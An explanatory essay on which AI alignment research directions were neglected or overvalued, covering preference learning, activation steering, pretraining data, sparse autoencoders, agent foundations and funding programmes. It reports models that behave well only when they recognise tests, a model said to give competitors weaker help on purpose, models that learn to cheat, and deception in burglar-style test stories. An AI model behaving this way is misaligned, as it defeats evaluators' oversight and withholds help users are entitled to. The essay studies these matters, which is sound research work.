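Whether agent foundations is undervalued depends on its chance of mattering, which isn't in the spreadsheet. Suppose interpretability has a 40% chance of mattering, the stakes are equal and returns diminish logarithmically. With 122 people in interpretability and 8 in agent foundations, one more researcher would do more good in agent foundations if its chance of mattering were above 40% × 8 ÷ 122, or about 2.6%. When agent foundations had 18 people, the threshold was 5.9%.

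MIRI's departure therefore made agent foundations look like a much better bet. It probably is one if MIRI's researchers left for reasons unrelated to the work's prospects. But if they left because they had learned that the approach was unlikely to succeed in time, its chance of mattering also fell, possibly by more than its headcount did.

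## Which alignment directions rose from neglect, and which fell from favour?

Alignment is a young field, but five of its directions have enough history to compare. Three rose from neglect: learning from human preferences, steering a model through its internal activations, and shaping behaviour through pretraining data. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpretability, became extremely popular and then disappointed many of the people developing them. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, lost its main institution.

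### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical reward for good behaviour that somebody has to write a formula for. In a game, the score can be the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a good conversation, or even for a graceful backflip.

In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin proposed letting a person supply the reward directly. Their system, TAMER, learned to play Tetris from a trainer who signalled approval or disapproval of its moves. Over the next few years several groups switched from asking people to grade a single attempt to asking them to pick the better of two, because people find that easier.

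This work remained a niche area of machine learning for about nine years. The systems that attracted attention then needed millions of attempts to learn a game, and no trainer could judge more than a tiny fraction of those attempts.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a way round this. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network then learns a reward that would explain the person's choices. If R₁ and R₀ are the total rewards that the network predicts for the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1, as *B-Pref* (2021) sets it out, is

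P = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₀ + e^R₁)

If the network predicts rewards of 3 and 2 for two options, the chance that a person prefers the first is about 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, and ordinary reinforcement learning then uses the predicted reward in place of a human judge. To save time, people compare only the pairs on which the predictions of several versions of the reward network differ most, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019).

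The method trained a system to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. It could teach a complex new behaviour with about an hour of human time.

The method took another five years to come into general use, and it needed language models to get there. A language model has already learned a great deal from text, so a modest number of human comparisons can change its behaviour a lot. Early in 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed that November.

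Nearly every chatbot now uses some descendant of the method. It is a large part of iterative alignment, the most heavily staffed direction in the field. Its best-known weakness is that people can reward only what they can judge. When a system's work becomes too complicated to check, training may favour answers that merely look right. The direction was clearly undervalued as a way to make AI useful, but how much it will help with systems far more capable than their supervisors is still uncertain.

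An observer in 2017 could have seen how much the method cut the human time required, and that this removed a known obstacle. Backpropagation showed the same sign in the 1970s. But an outside funder would have had little to add by then, because the paper came mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was one of its authors. A grant to one of the small academic groups around 2012 might have made more difference, though nobody then could have pointed to language models as the reason.

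### Steering a model by editing its activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In May 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues described on the Alignment Forum how to change a model's behaviour by adding to these numbers. They ran the model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is a steering vector, *v*. Adding it while the model processes something else pushes the output towards love:

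h′ = h + α × v

Here *h* is the original activation and α sets the strength. A negative α reverses the direction. The method needs no training and hardly any computing power.

Before Turner's group, researchers had used similar arithmetic on image generators for years, and a 2022 paper had found steering vectors for language models by a slower method. The quiet period after the forum post was short, and several academic groups published related techniques before the end of 2023. But more than two years passed after the post before a leading company relied on steering in its pre-release checks of a major model.

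Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests in 2025. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects on both honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and longer audits.

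The 8% is an imperfect measure of how the model would behave in real use, because steering pushes a model's activations away from their usual values, which can cause side effects. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is telling these side effects apart from a real change in test awareness. But without steering, Anthropic would have had only the misleading 0%.

Arb Research estimated in 2025 that 20 to 100 people worked on editing activations. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its Fable 5 model would quietly give less effective help to people trying to build competing frontier models. A passage quoted by Willison (2026) lists steering vectors, which edit activations, among the possible methods. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction.

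The early evidence for steering was unusually easy to check because Turner's group used GPT-2 XL, which anyone could download. A sceptical funder could have asked a student to repeat the experiment in a day or two. A successful replication would have justified a modest grant, though it would not have shown how reliable steering is, which researchers still dispute, or that models would learn to recognise tests.

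### Shaping behaviour through pretraining data

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it to behave well. In early 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues asked why developers should let a model learn to imitate bad text and then try to undo that learning.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared five ways of bringing human preferences into pretraining, using three kinds of undesirable output: offensive text, personal information and badly formatted code. In the best method, which was also one of the simplest, an automatic scorer marked each passage as good or bad, and the model learned from both kinds along with their marks. When the model was used, the developers put the "good" mark in front of its output. This cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary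 pretraining followed by correction.

For two years, few people followed this up. Even in 2025, Arb Research's review listed only two outputs on adjusting alignment during pretraining, plus one it counted as "sort-of" belonging there, compared with 16 on adjusting it afterwards. Cost is probably the main reason. A researcher can correct an existing model in hours, but each pretraining experiment requires training a new model. Korbak's group had used very small models, and only a well-funded laboratory could find out whether the result held for large ones.

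Interest grew in 2025 for two reasons. One was the spread of models that anyone can download, since users can easily remove safety training added at the end. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text useful for making biological weapons out of the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it. But it could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering isn't enough by itself.

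The other reason was a suspicion that models might learn to behave like the dangerous AI in stories they were trained on. Researchers at Anthropic found early in 2025 that training a model on documents about cheating on tasks made it more likely to cheat. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues added many documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data, and its misalignment score fell from 45% to 9%. The tests used a mid-sized model, and later safety training weakened the effect without removing it.

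This direction has risen much less than the other two. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work on data filtering and 1 to 10 on the influence of stories about AI, and it describes funding for the latter as "unclear, niche". Readers of Korbak's paper in 2023 could already see a large effect compared with the standard method. The obvious next step was to repeat the comparison on a bigger model. This is one of the few cases where a funder could have identified the missing experiment and paid for it immediately. It would have cost far more than an ordinary grant but far less than a leading model.

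### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpretability researchers want to read a model's concepts from its activations, but this is hard to do from single neurons because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network trained to find those directions.

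The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a program rebuild small patches of nature photographs from a set of learned patterns, using as few patterns as possible for each patch. The program learned short edges at various positions and angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. This suggested that limiting the number of patterns active at once could uncover real structure.

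An SAE does the same with activations. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from them:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each *d* is the direction of one learned feature and each *z* measures how active that feature is. (A constant term is left out here.) Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

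The first part penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. The second part is necessary because there are more features than dimensions, so the same activation has many perfect descriptions. For example, a plane can have three feature directions at equal angles: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (2, 0) equals twice the first direction, but it also equals three times the first plus one each of the others. The activity totals 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the activity penalty steers training towards the first.

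Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a Google model whose activations at each layer have 2,304 numbers. At a typical setting, about 160 features (0.2%) are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. Early SAEs had features for legal language and DNA sequences, among many others.

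### The rush

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using SAEs to tackle superposition in a 2022 forum post. Little followed until September 2023, less than a year later, when Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues showed that the method worked on small language models. Anthropic published similar results the next month. By the summer of 2024, Anthropic had applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI to GPT-4. Google DeepMind then released a free collection of SAEs covering every layer of its Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind wrote that its interpretability team had named scaling SAEs up and studying them further as its two main goals in spring 2024.

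Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would be a general method of turning any activation into readable concepts. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so developers mostly measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. New designs kept improving on this measure, but it is close to what SAEs are trained to do, and it was unclear how much these improvements mattered.

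In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team, reported a more demanding test, which was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks. The rival method was a *linear probe*, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results.

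The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat an alarming text in capitals. They expected the probe to perform better on familiar prompts because it was trained on labelled examples, but thought a detector built on a few clean concepts would work better on new prompts.

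On the new prompts, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999, so it almost always ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Detectors that used one SAE feature did not fit even the training data well. Detectors with about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but still did worse than the probe on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs also lost useful information. On familiar prompts, a linear probe using the SAE's reconstructed activations scored only 0.002 lower than one using the original activations, but on new prompts it scored 0.048 lower.

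Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAEs lost. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have failed to learn the right ones. The team came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should be expected to win. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the SAEs, because the team had used them to find a flaw in the data and fixed it before training the probes. All the questions had been among the harmless examples, so the probes might otherwise have learned to look for question marks.

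Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, moved most of their effort elsewhere and speculated that the field was "over-invested". They also pointed to disappointing results from other groups. The result closest to their own came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that simple methods could equal SAEs at several tasks that had seemed to suit SAEs. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that promising results misled them at first, and that the SAEs' advantage vanished whenever they tried hard to find a strong rival method.

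The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But they had helped build the SAEs they were criticising, so they had little reason to want this result.

### The pragmatic turn

At the end of 2025, the DeepMind team drew on its experience to adopt a general policy called "pragmatic interpretability". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes it as a shift from complete reverse-engineering to work that researchers can test on today's models. Each project should have a *proxy task*, an objective test related to a real safety goal, and researchers should try the simplest methods first. They may explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks the team looks for a task that would confirm any insight they have gained.

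Alongside the policy, the team reviews its past work. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper it learned little about whether they could do what people hoped. The team thinks it would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that proxy tasks make interpretability compete with methods that don't look inside the model. Researchers then continue only the work that beats those methods, even if it explains nothing. This is a real danger, particularly for research whose first results are weak. Werbos's backpropagation would have passed a test on the exclusive-or function, but neural networks would have failed most practical comparisons in 1995. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and a second group tries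 to find it.

### What sparse autoencoders may still be good for

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that the negative results all come from tasks in which people already know the concept they are looking for, so they can collect labelled examples and train a probe. An SAE needs no labels and can suggest concepts nobody had thought of, such as a bias in a model that predicts patients' health.

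The DeepMind team largely agrees. It credits SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and with helping to uncover a hidden goal. SAEs also helped in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, SAE features connected with evaluations became more active during training, which gave researchers a reason to look for test awareness.

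Newer tools are also competing for this role. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, an auditor with this tool found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other interpretability tools. The tool takes a lot of compute to run and sometimes invents details.

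Other results from 2026 raise doubts about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each appearing at a realistic frequency, and tested how many of these features four SAE designs would recover. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

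They then trained SAEs on real models while keeping some parts random. These scored about as well as normal SAEs, with 0.87 compared with 0.90 for how well a feature's label predicted when it would be active, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for precise edits to a model's knowledge. However, one of the three random versions let each feature turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The result is better evidence against the tests than against SAEs. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, likewise found that two measures in the standard set of SAE tests are too unreliable to use.

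The most thorough overview, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), surveys 138 studies and traces much of the disagreement about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to researchers asking different questions. A feature can have a clear meaning even if the model doesn't use it, and it can be useful for control even if its explanation is wrong. Results also depend heavily on which method SAEs are compared with. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, steering with ordinary activations scored 84.5 and steering with SAE features scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

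Researchers still use and study SAEs. Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 people did this kind of work in 2025, and listed 44 outputs. Anthropic used SAE features as one of several practical tools to assess Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new SAE variant in June.

### Was the rush a mistake?

It was reasonable to pursue the method because it had a good precedent in neuroscience, a clear theory of why it should work and striking early examples. If it had delivered what people hoped, it would have made nearly every other problem in interpretability easier.

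Researchers scaled up SAEs for too long before making a simple comparison with linear probes. Linear probes were common well before 2023, and training an SAE on a small model takes about 12 hours on one GPU, yet 17 months passed between Anthropic's first paper and the DeepMind report. If 50 to 100 people were already working on SAEs in 2024, and an earlier comparison had moved a quarter of them to something else for a year, it would have freed 13 to 25 person-years, which is more than a year's work by everyone McAleese counted in agent foundations.

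But an earlier test might not have settled much, because SAEs were improving quickly and supporters could have blamed a bad result in early 2024 on immature tools. The rush of SAE research also produced the large free collections of SAEs that made careful comparisons easy. The rush was therefore a fair test of the most ambitious hope, that SAEs would make models broadly readable, though it was slow and used a lot of resources. The narrower claim that SAEs can find unknown concepts has had much less testing, and a few groups should probably continue with it.

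In late 2023, an observer could have seen a warning sign in the early papers' comparing SAE features mainly with single neurons and other automatic ways of splitting up activations. An engineer trying to detect something specific would have used none of these. A funder could have made the next grant depend on a comparison with the best simple alternative.

### The decline of agent foundations

MIRI set out the agent foundations programme in 2014. Its researchers wanted to understand highly capable agents before anyone built them. They asked how an agent should reason about a world it is part of, how it should choose between actions, and how it could trust a more capable successor it had designed. They studied idealised agents because nobody knew what real ones would look like.

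This direction was prominent in alignment for several years, when the field was tiny, though most machine-learning researchers ignored it. Its best-known result is logical induction, a 2016 procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. It has impressive long-run guarantees but is far too slow to use. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Most of its technical advisers were still sceptical, but one highly regarded machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. This is close to the single-champion rule that some venture capital firms use.

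Language models then changed what most people in the field wanted to study. Researchers could run experiments on systems that were starting to look capable and sometimes deceptive, and these systems did not much resemble the agents in MIRI's theorems. MIRI itself had come to think alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and in January 2024 it announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year.

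Some of these researchers have continued their work elsewhere, often under other headings. Arb Research lists Abram Demski under tiling agents, the study of how an agent could modify itself while keeping its goals, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts under natural abstractions.

People who think the field left this work too soon have a serious argument. Experiments on current models may not reveal how much more capable systems will behave, especially if those systems can recognise tests or redesign themselves. In that case, someone has to work out what it would mean for such a system to stay aligned, and early theory rarely produces anything that looks useful to outsiders. If people left mainly because results were slow to come, as Wentworth's streetlight argument would predict, their departure is weak evidence about the work's value.

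The main counterargument is that theorists need some way to discover their mistakes. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe anything a company will build. After ten years, no major company was training its models differently because of a theorem from agent foundations. Google DeepMind's team, which wants its work to be useful within about ten years, compares basic science without clear milestones to fumbling in the dark.

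MIRI left agent foundations because it judged that there was too little time to solve the problems, and it didn't claim to have found them unimportant. The lack of time makes the work less likely to matter, but mainly if AI development continues at its present speed. If governments slowed it down, as MIRI now urges, the work would be more likely to matter, so a donor who expects a long delay should value it much more than one who expects none. AI systems have also become very good at proving theorems, which should make the mathematics easier, though it is less clear how much they help in choosing the right definitions.

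By 2018 it was clear that MIRI's work was original and had no application, but the same was true of some ideas that later succeeded, so an early observer had little basis for predicting whether it would succeed. The one useful check would have been to ask MIRI which result would, within five years, change how somebody trained or tested a real system.

### What the five cases have in common

| Direction | First stated | Turning point | What changed | Early check |
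|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 2008 | 2017, then general use in 2022 | Less human time needed, then language models | Hours of human time per task |
| Activation steering | 2023 | 2025 | Models recognised safety tests | Repeat it on a public model |
| Pretraining data | 2023 | 2025–26 | Downloadable models and larger experiments | Repeat it on a bigger model |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2022 | Rush in 2023, setback in 2025 | Comparison with linear probes | Make that comparison sooner |
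| Agent foundations | 2014 | 2024 | Language models, and MIRI's view of the time left | Hardly any |

All three directions that rose had an early, measurable result that took few resources to produce. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did too, so such a result isn't enough to identify a direction that will rise. The baseline the method was compared against seems more informative. Korbak's group compared its method with what developers normally did, while SAE researchers took much longer to make an equivalent comparison.

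Early funders also had little time to act. Steering went from a forum post to several academic papers within months, and SAEs became fashionable in less than a year. Preference learning took the longest to catch on, and did so only after two leading laboratories adopted it. A funder who needs a year to approve a grant would have missed most of these chances.

But these five cases are a small, non-random sample. Three were included because they rose, and two because their troubles are well known. Directions that a few people tried and quietly dropped are missing, though they are probably the most common kind. The selection of successes is also biased, because the main evidence of success is that companies adopted them. Companies adopt what helps with their current models, so an idea that will matter only for later systems could not have been included.

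Even a sign that all three successes showed would prove little. If only 37% of successful directions had the sign, three successes would still all show it about one time in 20. A funder starting from the medical base rate would need the sign to appear in roughly fewer than one failed direction in 20. To be reasonably confident of that, someone would have to examine about 59 failures and find the sign in none of them. Arb Research keeps track of alignment work that didn't succeed, and that would be a sensible place to start.

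## What have deliberate searches for neglected alignment work found?

A programme that searches for overlooked work has to choose before anyone knows the outcome. Its record, if somebody keeps one, would therefore be better evidence of whether people can spot such work early than the five directions above. Nobody planned their rise and fall, so it is easy to explain in hindsight.

### A small call in 2017

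In *Funding for alignment research* (2017), Paul Christiano offered about $120,000 to independent researchers, at $10,000 a month for up to a year. He expected the money to go to topics outside the usual machine learning paradigms, or to people with unusual backgrounds.

Christiano's call listed 20 topics he found interesting and thought likely to be neglected. One was "scalable transparency", or understanding a model's internal behaviour well enough to prevent exotic failures. That describes much of today's interpretability research, now one of the most heavily staffed parts of the field. The list looks perceptive, though Christiano may have helped make its topics popular, since he was influential and worked on several of them himself.

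The grants are harder to judge than the list because the call doesn't say what the recipients worked on. In the first round, one person received $20,000 and two others received $10,000 each. Christiano made the decisions alone and warned that he would probably fund areas he already understood, which is a handicap in a search for overlooked work.

The best idea in the call was a way to score grants afterwards. A researcher could ask Christiano how much he would have paid for the finished work in hindsight, then sell him up to half the credit at that price:

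next payment = value in hindsight × share of credit sold

In Christiano's example, Alice receives $60,000 for six months. He values her results at $300,000, and she sells 30% of the credit for $90,000, which funds her next six months. Researchers have a reason to ask for the valuation, and the funder gets an estimate of what each grant achieved. Each estimate would be only one person's opinion, but comparing the estimates with the original applications would show how often he had chosen well. Christiano has since stopped making grants.

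### Many shots on goal

AE Studio is a software consultancy that used its profits to work on brain-computer interfaces. In December 2023, when it had about 150 staff, it announced an alignment agenda built around "neglected approaches". It still argues that the space of plausible directions is vast and mostly unexplored, while talent and money concentrate on a few "consensus agendas", so it wants to try many approaches.

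The agenda supported this with a formula. If each of *N* approaches has an independent chance *p* of being crucial, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 100 approaches and a 1% chance for each, the answer is about 63%. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on what goes into it:

| Assumption | 10 approaches | 100 approaches | 1,000 approaches |
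|---|---|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% each, independent | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% each on average, with a 90% chance that all fail together | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

The middle row uses the base rate from medical papers. In the last row, the approaches share an assumption, such as that the human brain is a good guide to alignment. If that assumption is wrong, they all fail, and if it is right, each has a 10% chance of working. Going from 100 approaches to 1,000 then barely raises the chance that at least one works.

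The formula also gives the chance that the set contains a crucial approach, which is higher than the chance of finding it. In its entry on the agenda, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, Arb Research estimates that 15 people work on it full-time. If they divided their time evenly among 100 approaches, each could get about eight weeks of one person's time a year.

AE Studio began with ten ideas, chosen partly to suit its own skills. Three would use brain-computer interfaces to make alignment researchers more capable, map human values, or train AI systems on brain signals. Others included copying the brain's mechanisms for empathy, building provably safe systems, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. AE Studio also planned small prizes for other people's ideas. This was far from a full search for neglected alignment work, though starting with the team's strengths was reasonable.

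AE Studio also says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve alignment before AI reaches general human ability. That is a reason to want alternatives, but researchers who doubt the popular methods may think the neglected ones are even worse.

### Training a model to treat others like itself

The agenda's best-known product comes from the idea about empathy. Neuroscientists have found that brain responses to one's own distress and to other people's overlap more in unusually altruistic people and less in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) asked whether increasing a similar overlap inside a language model would make it more honest.

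They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. One prompt says that "you" are planning to steal an item and asks which room you would point out to yourself. The other says the same about Bob. The researchers ran the model on both prompts, recorded *n* activations at one layer, and trained the model to reduce the average squared difference between them:

L = [(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²] ÷ n

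Here *a* stands for the activations on the "you" prompt and *b* for those on the Bob prompt. The training data contained no examples of honest answers.

In the main test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. It wants to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room the object is in. Carauleanu and colleagues counted it as deception if the model named the room with the cheap object. They trained each model five times and tested each version on 250 variants of the story:

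| Model | Deceptive at first | After a request to be honest | After overlap training | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26, 7.30 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 |

The effect partly carried over to other stories. In a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. In an escape room, it fell to 59% in Mistral and to below 7% in both larger models.

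Results were similar in a simple game where one agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal and earned a reward for luring a second agent to the wrong one. After overlap training, the first agent behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

### Honesty or confusion?

The burglar test can't distinguish a model that is honest from one that confuses Bob with itself. A model whose goal is to get the expensive object would recommend that object's room to itself. If training makes it process "Bob" more like "yourself", it will name the same room to Bob, which is also the honest answer. To illustrate this worry, critics on alignment forums say that when a person wants coffee, the AI should fetch the person a coffee, not get one for itself.

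Carauleanu and colleagues partly checked for this by asking the models where Bob believed an object was, when Bob had seen it somewhere else. Two models still answered perfectly and the largest scored 95.2%, so they could keep track of Bob's beliefs. But the coffee problem is about what Bob wants. A harder test would have Bob ask for the cheap object, so that an honest model and a confused one would name different rooms.

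The comparison was also weak, because the baseline, a one-sentence request for honesty, barely changed the models' behaviour. The obvious method to compare against is ordinary training on a similar number of honest answers. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders waited too long to make the same kind of comparison.

Other details make the explanation less certain. In Gemma, deception fell sharply while the researchers' main measure of overlap did not change. They then found a drop in the difference between self and other in a different set of layers. Mistral's baseline rate of deceiving Bob also depended on trivial wording. Renaming him Oliver raised the rate from 73.6% to 86.4%, and changing the name, the goal and the question together lowered it to 40.4%. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reported a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for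 the same model.

Supporters of the method point out that it changes how a model represents people, while most training rewards what a model says, which a scheming system could fake. Sceptics reply that a highly capable system will still know the difference between itself and others, and may undo the training once it reflects on its goals. Experiments that use a text story about burglars can't settle this disagreement.

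Repeating the experiment could at least settle whether the basic result holds up. This would take little compute, since training all three models five times took about 65 minutes on one GPU. It is unclear whether anyone outside AE Studio has done so.

In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) take inspiration from the method but call it "primarily intuition-driven" and note that it depends on finding where a model represents itself and others. Their alternative uses an agent's own way of making decisions as a template for recognising other agents. In a small grid world, a system that started from an agent trained to collect food learned to imitate a different agent that was heading for an edge, even with a randomly moving decoy present. This is a new line of work and does not test the original claim about honesty.

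### A better result by another route

AE Studio's most convincing result so far has little to do with its original list. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that includes two Anthropic researchers, describes a model trained with removable parts. Each layer has a main section and a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. A developer can switch the module off for the public and leave it on for trusted scientists.

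The natural alternative is to train a separate model for each group of users and leave out the unwanted text. In a test on children's stories, the modular model needed one training run instead of five and was nearly as good as separate models on topics it was supposed to keep (0.95 compared with 0.96, where 1 matches an ordinary model). It was similarly bad at topics it was supposed to lose. The pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The lost abilities were also harder to restore than when researchers tried to remove them after training, though an attacker with much more data than Roland and colleagues allowed would probably recover some of them.

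Unlike the overlap experiments, this one compared its method with strong alternatives. But it combined techniques that other people had already published, and one of the Anthropic researchers had helped develop the most important one. AE Studio seems to have contributed mainly engineers who could build and test a promising idea at scale, which may be more useful than finding an idea nobody has heard of. The clearest sign of success would be a leading company training its models this way.

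### When a neglected idea could do harm

A reply to AE Studio's agenda argued that importance, tractability and neglectedness are not enough, because some neglected work could make things worse. It singled out the plan to train AI systems on brain signals. An AI system rewarded for producing a certain signal might learn to manipulate the person's brain and ignore what the person wants. AE Studio shared this concern but expected any contribution it made to dangerous progress to be negligible compared with what others were already doing.

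The objection matters because the shots-on-goal formula applies to harm as well. If each of 100 approaches has an independent 1% chance of doing serious harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Small grants limit the money a failed project can waste, but they don't limit this risk very well, because a harmful idea that works can spread far beyond its original funders.

The danger is greater because AE Studio looks for "negative alignment taxes", methods that make models both safer and more capable. Companies are more likely to adopt these methods, and AE Studio thinks no others will survive as AI systems improve. But the methods may also speed up the development of systems nobody knows how to control. In 2017, Christiano had asked for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, which is nearly the opposite.

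### Recruiting other fields

The Alignment Project looked for overlooked ideas by inviting people from other disciplines, which is where most of the top sleeping beauties found their eventual readers. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) says that alignment needs experts who "may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI wrote separate research agendas for different fields, so newcomers didn't have to guess what would be useful:

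- UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks for incentives that would steer AI agents towards good outcomes even when they act strategically.
- UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks how to correct the systematic mistakes people make when they judge an AI system's work, since those judgments train the next version.
- UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks when a weaker supervisor can reliably check a stronger system, and welcomes proofs that it can't.

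The invitation succeeded at least in recruitment, bringing UK AISI 800 or more applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 winning projects came from only 8 countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

About seven in eight applicants were rejected at the first stage, while about 60% of the 101 shortlisted won a grant. The published timetable allowed one week for the first stage, which would have meant reviewing more than 160 applications per working day. UK AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. Only innovation clearly favours unfamiliar ideas, and the medical school experiment found that expert evaluators marked down the most novel proposals. But shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their plans with a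 sponsor from the programme, which probably helped newcomers most.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it says it wants outside work that is "uncorrelated" with its own and would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working. It also says it had no influence over which projects won.

One of the winning projects belongs to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They study mechanism design (choosing rules so that self-interested people behave well) and information design (choosing who knows what). One part of the project concerns "memory design". Developers can make an AI system remember or forget, which an employer can't do with a worker.

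Erasing a system's memory of past tests might help by making tests harder for it to recognise. Suppose a system gains 1 point whenever it misbehaves in real use and loses 9 whenever it misbehaves in a test. If it can recognise tests, it will behave well only during tests. If it can't, and a share *q* of its tasks are tests, misbehaving gains it an average of 1 − *q* points per task and loses it an average of 9*q*, so it will behave well all the time once *q* is above 10%. However, models already recognise many tests without remembering past ones.

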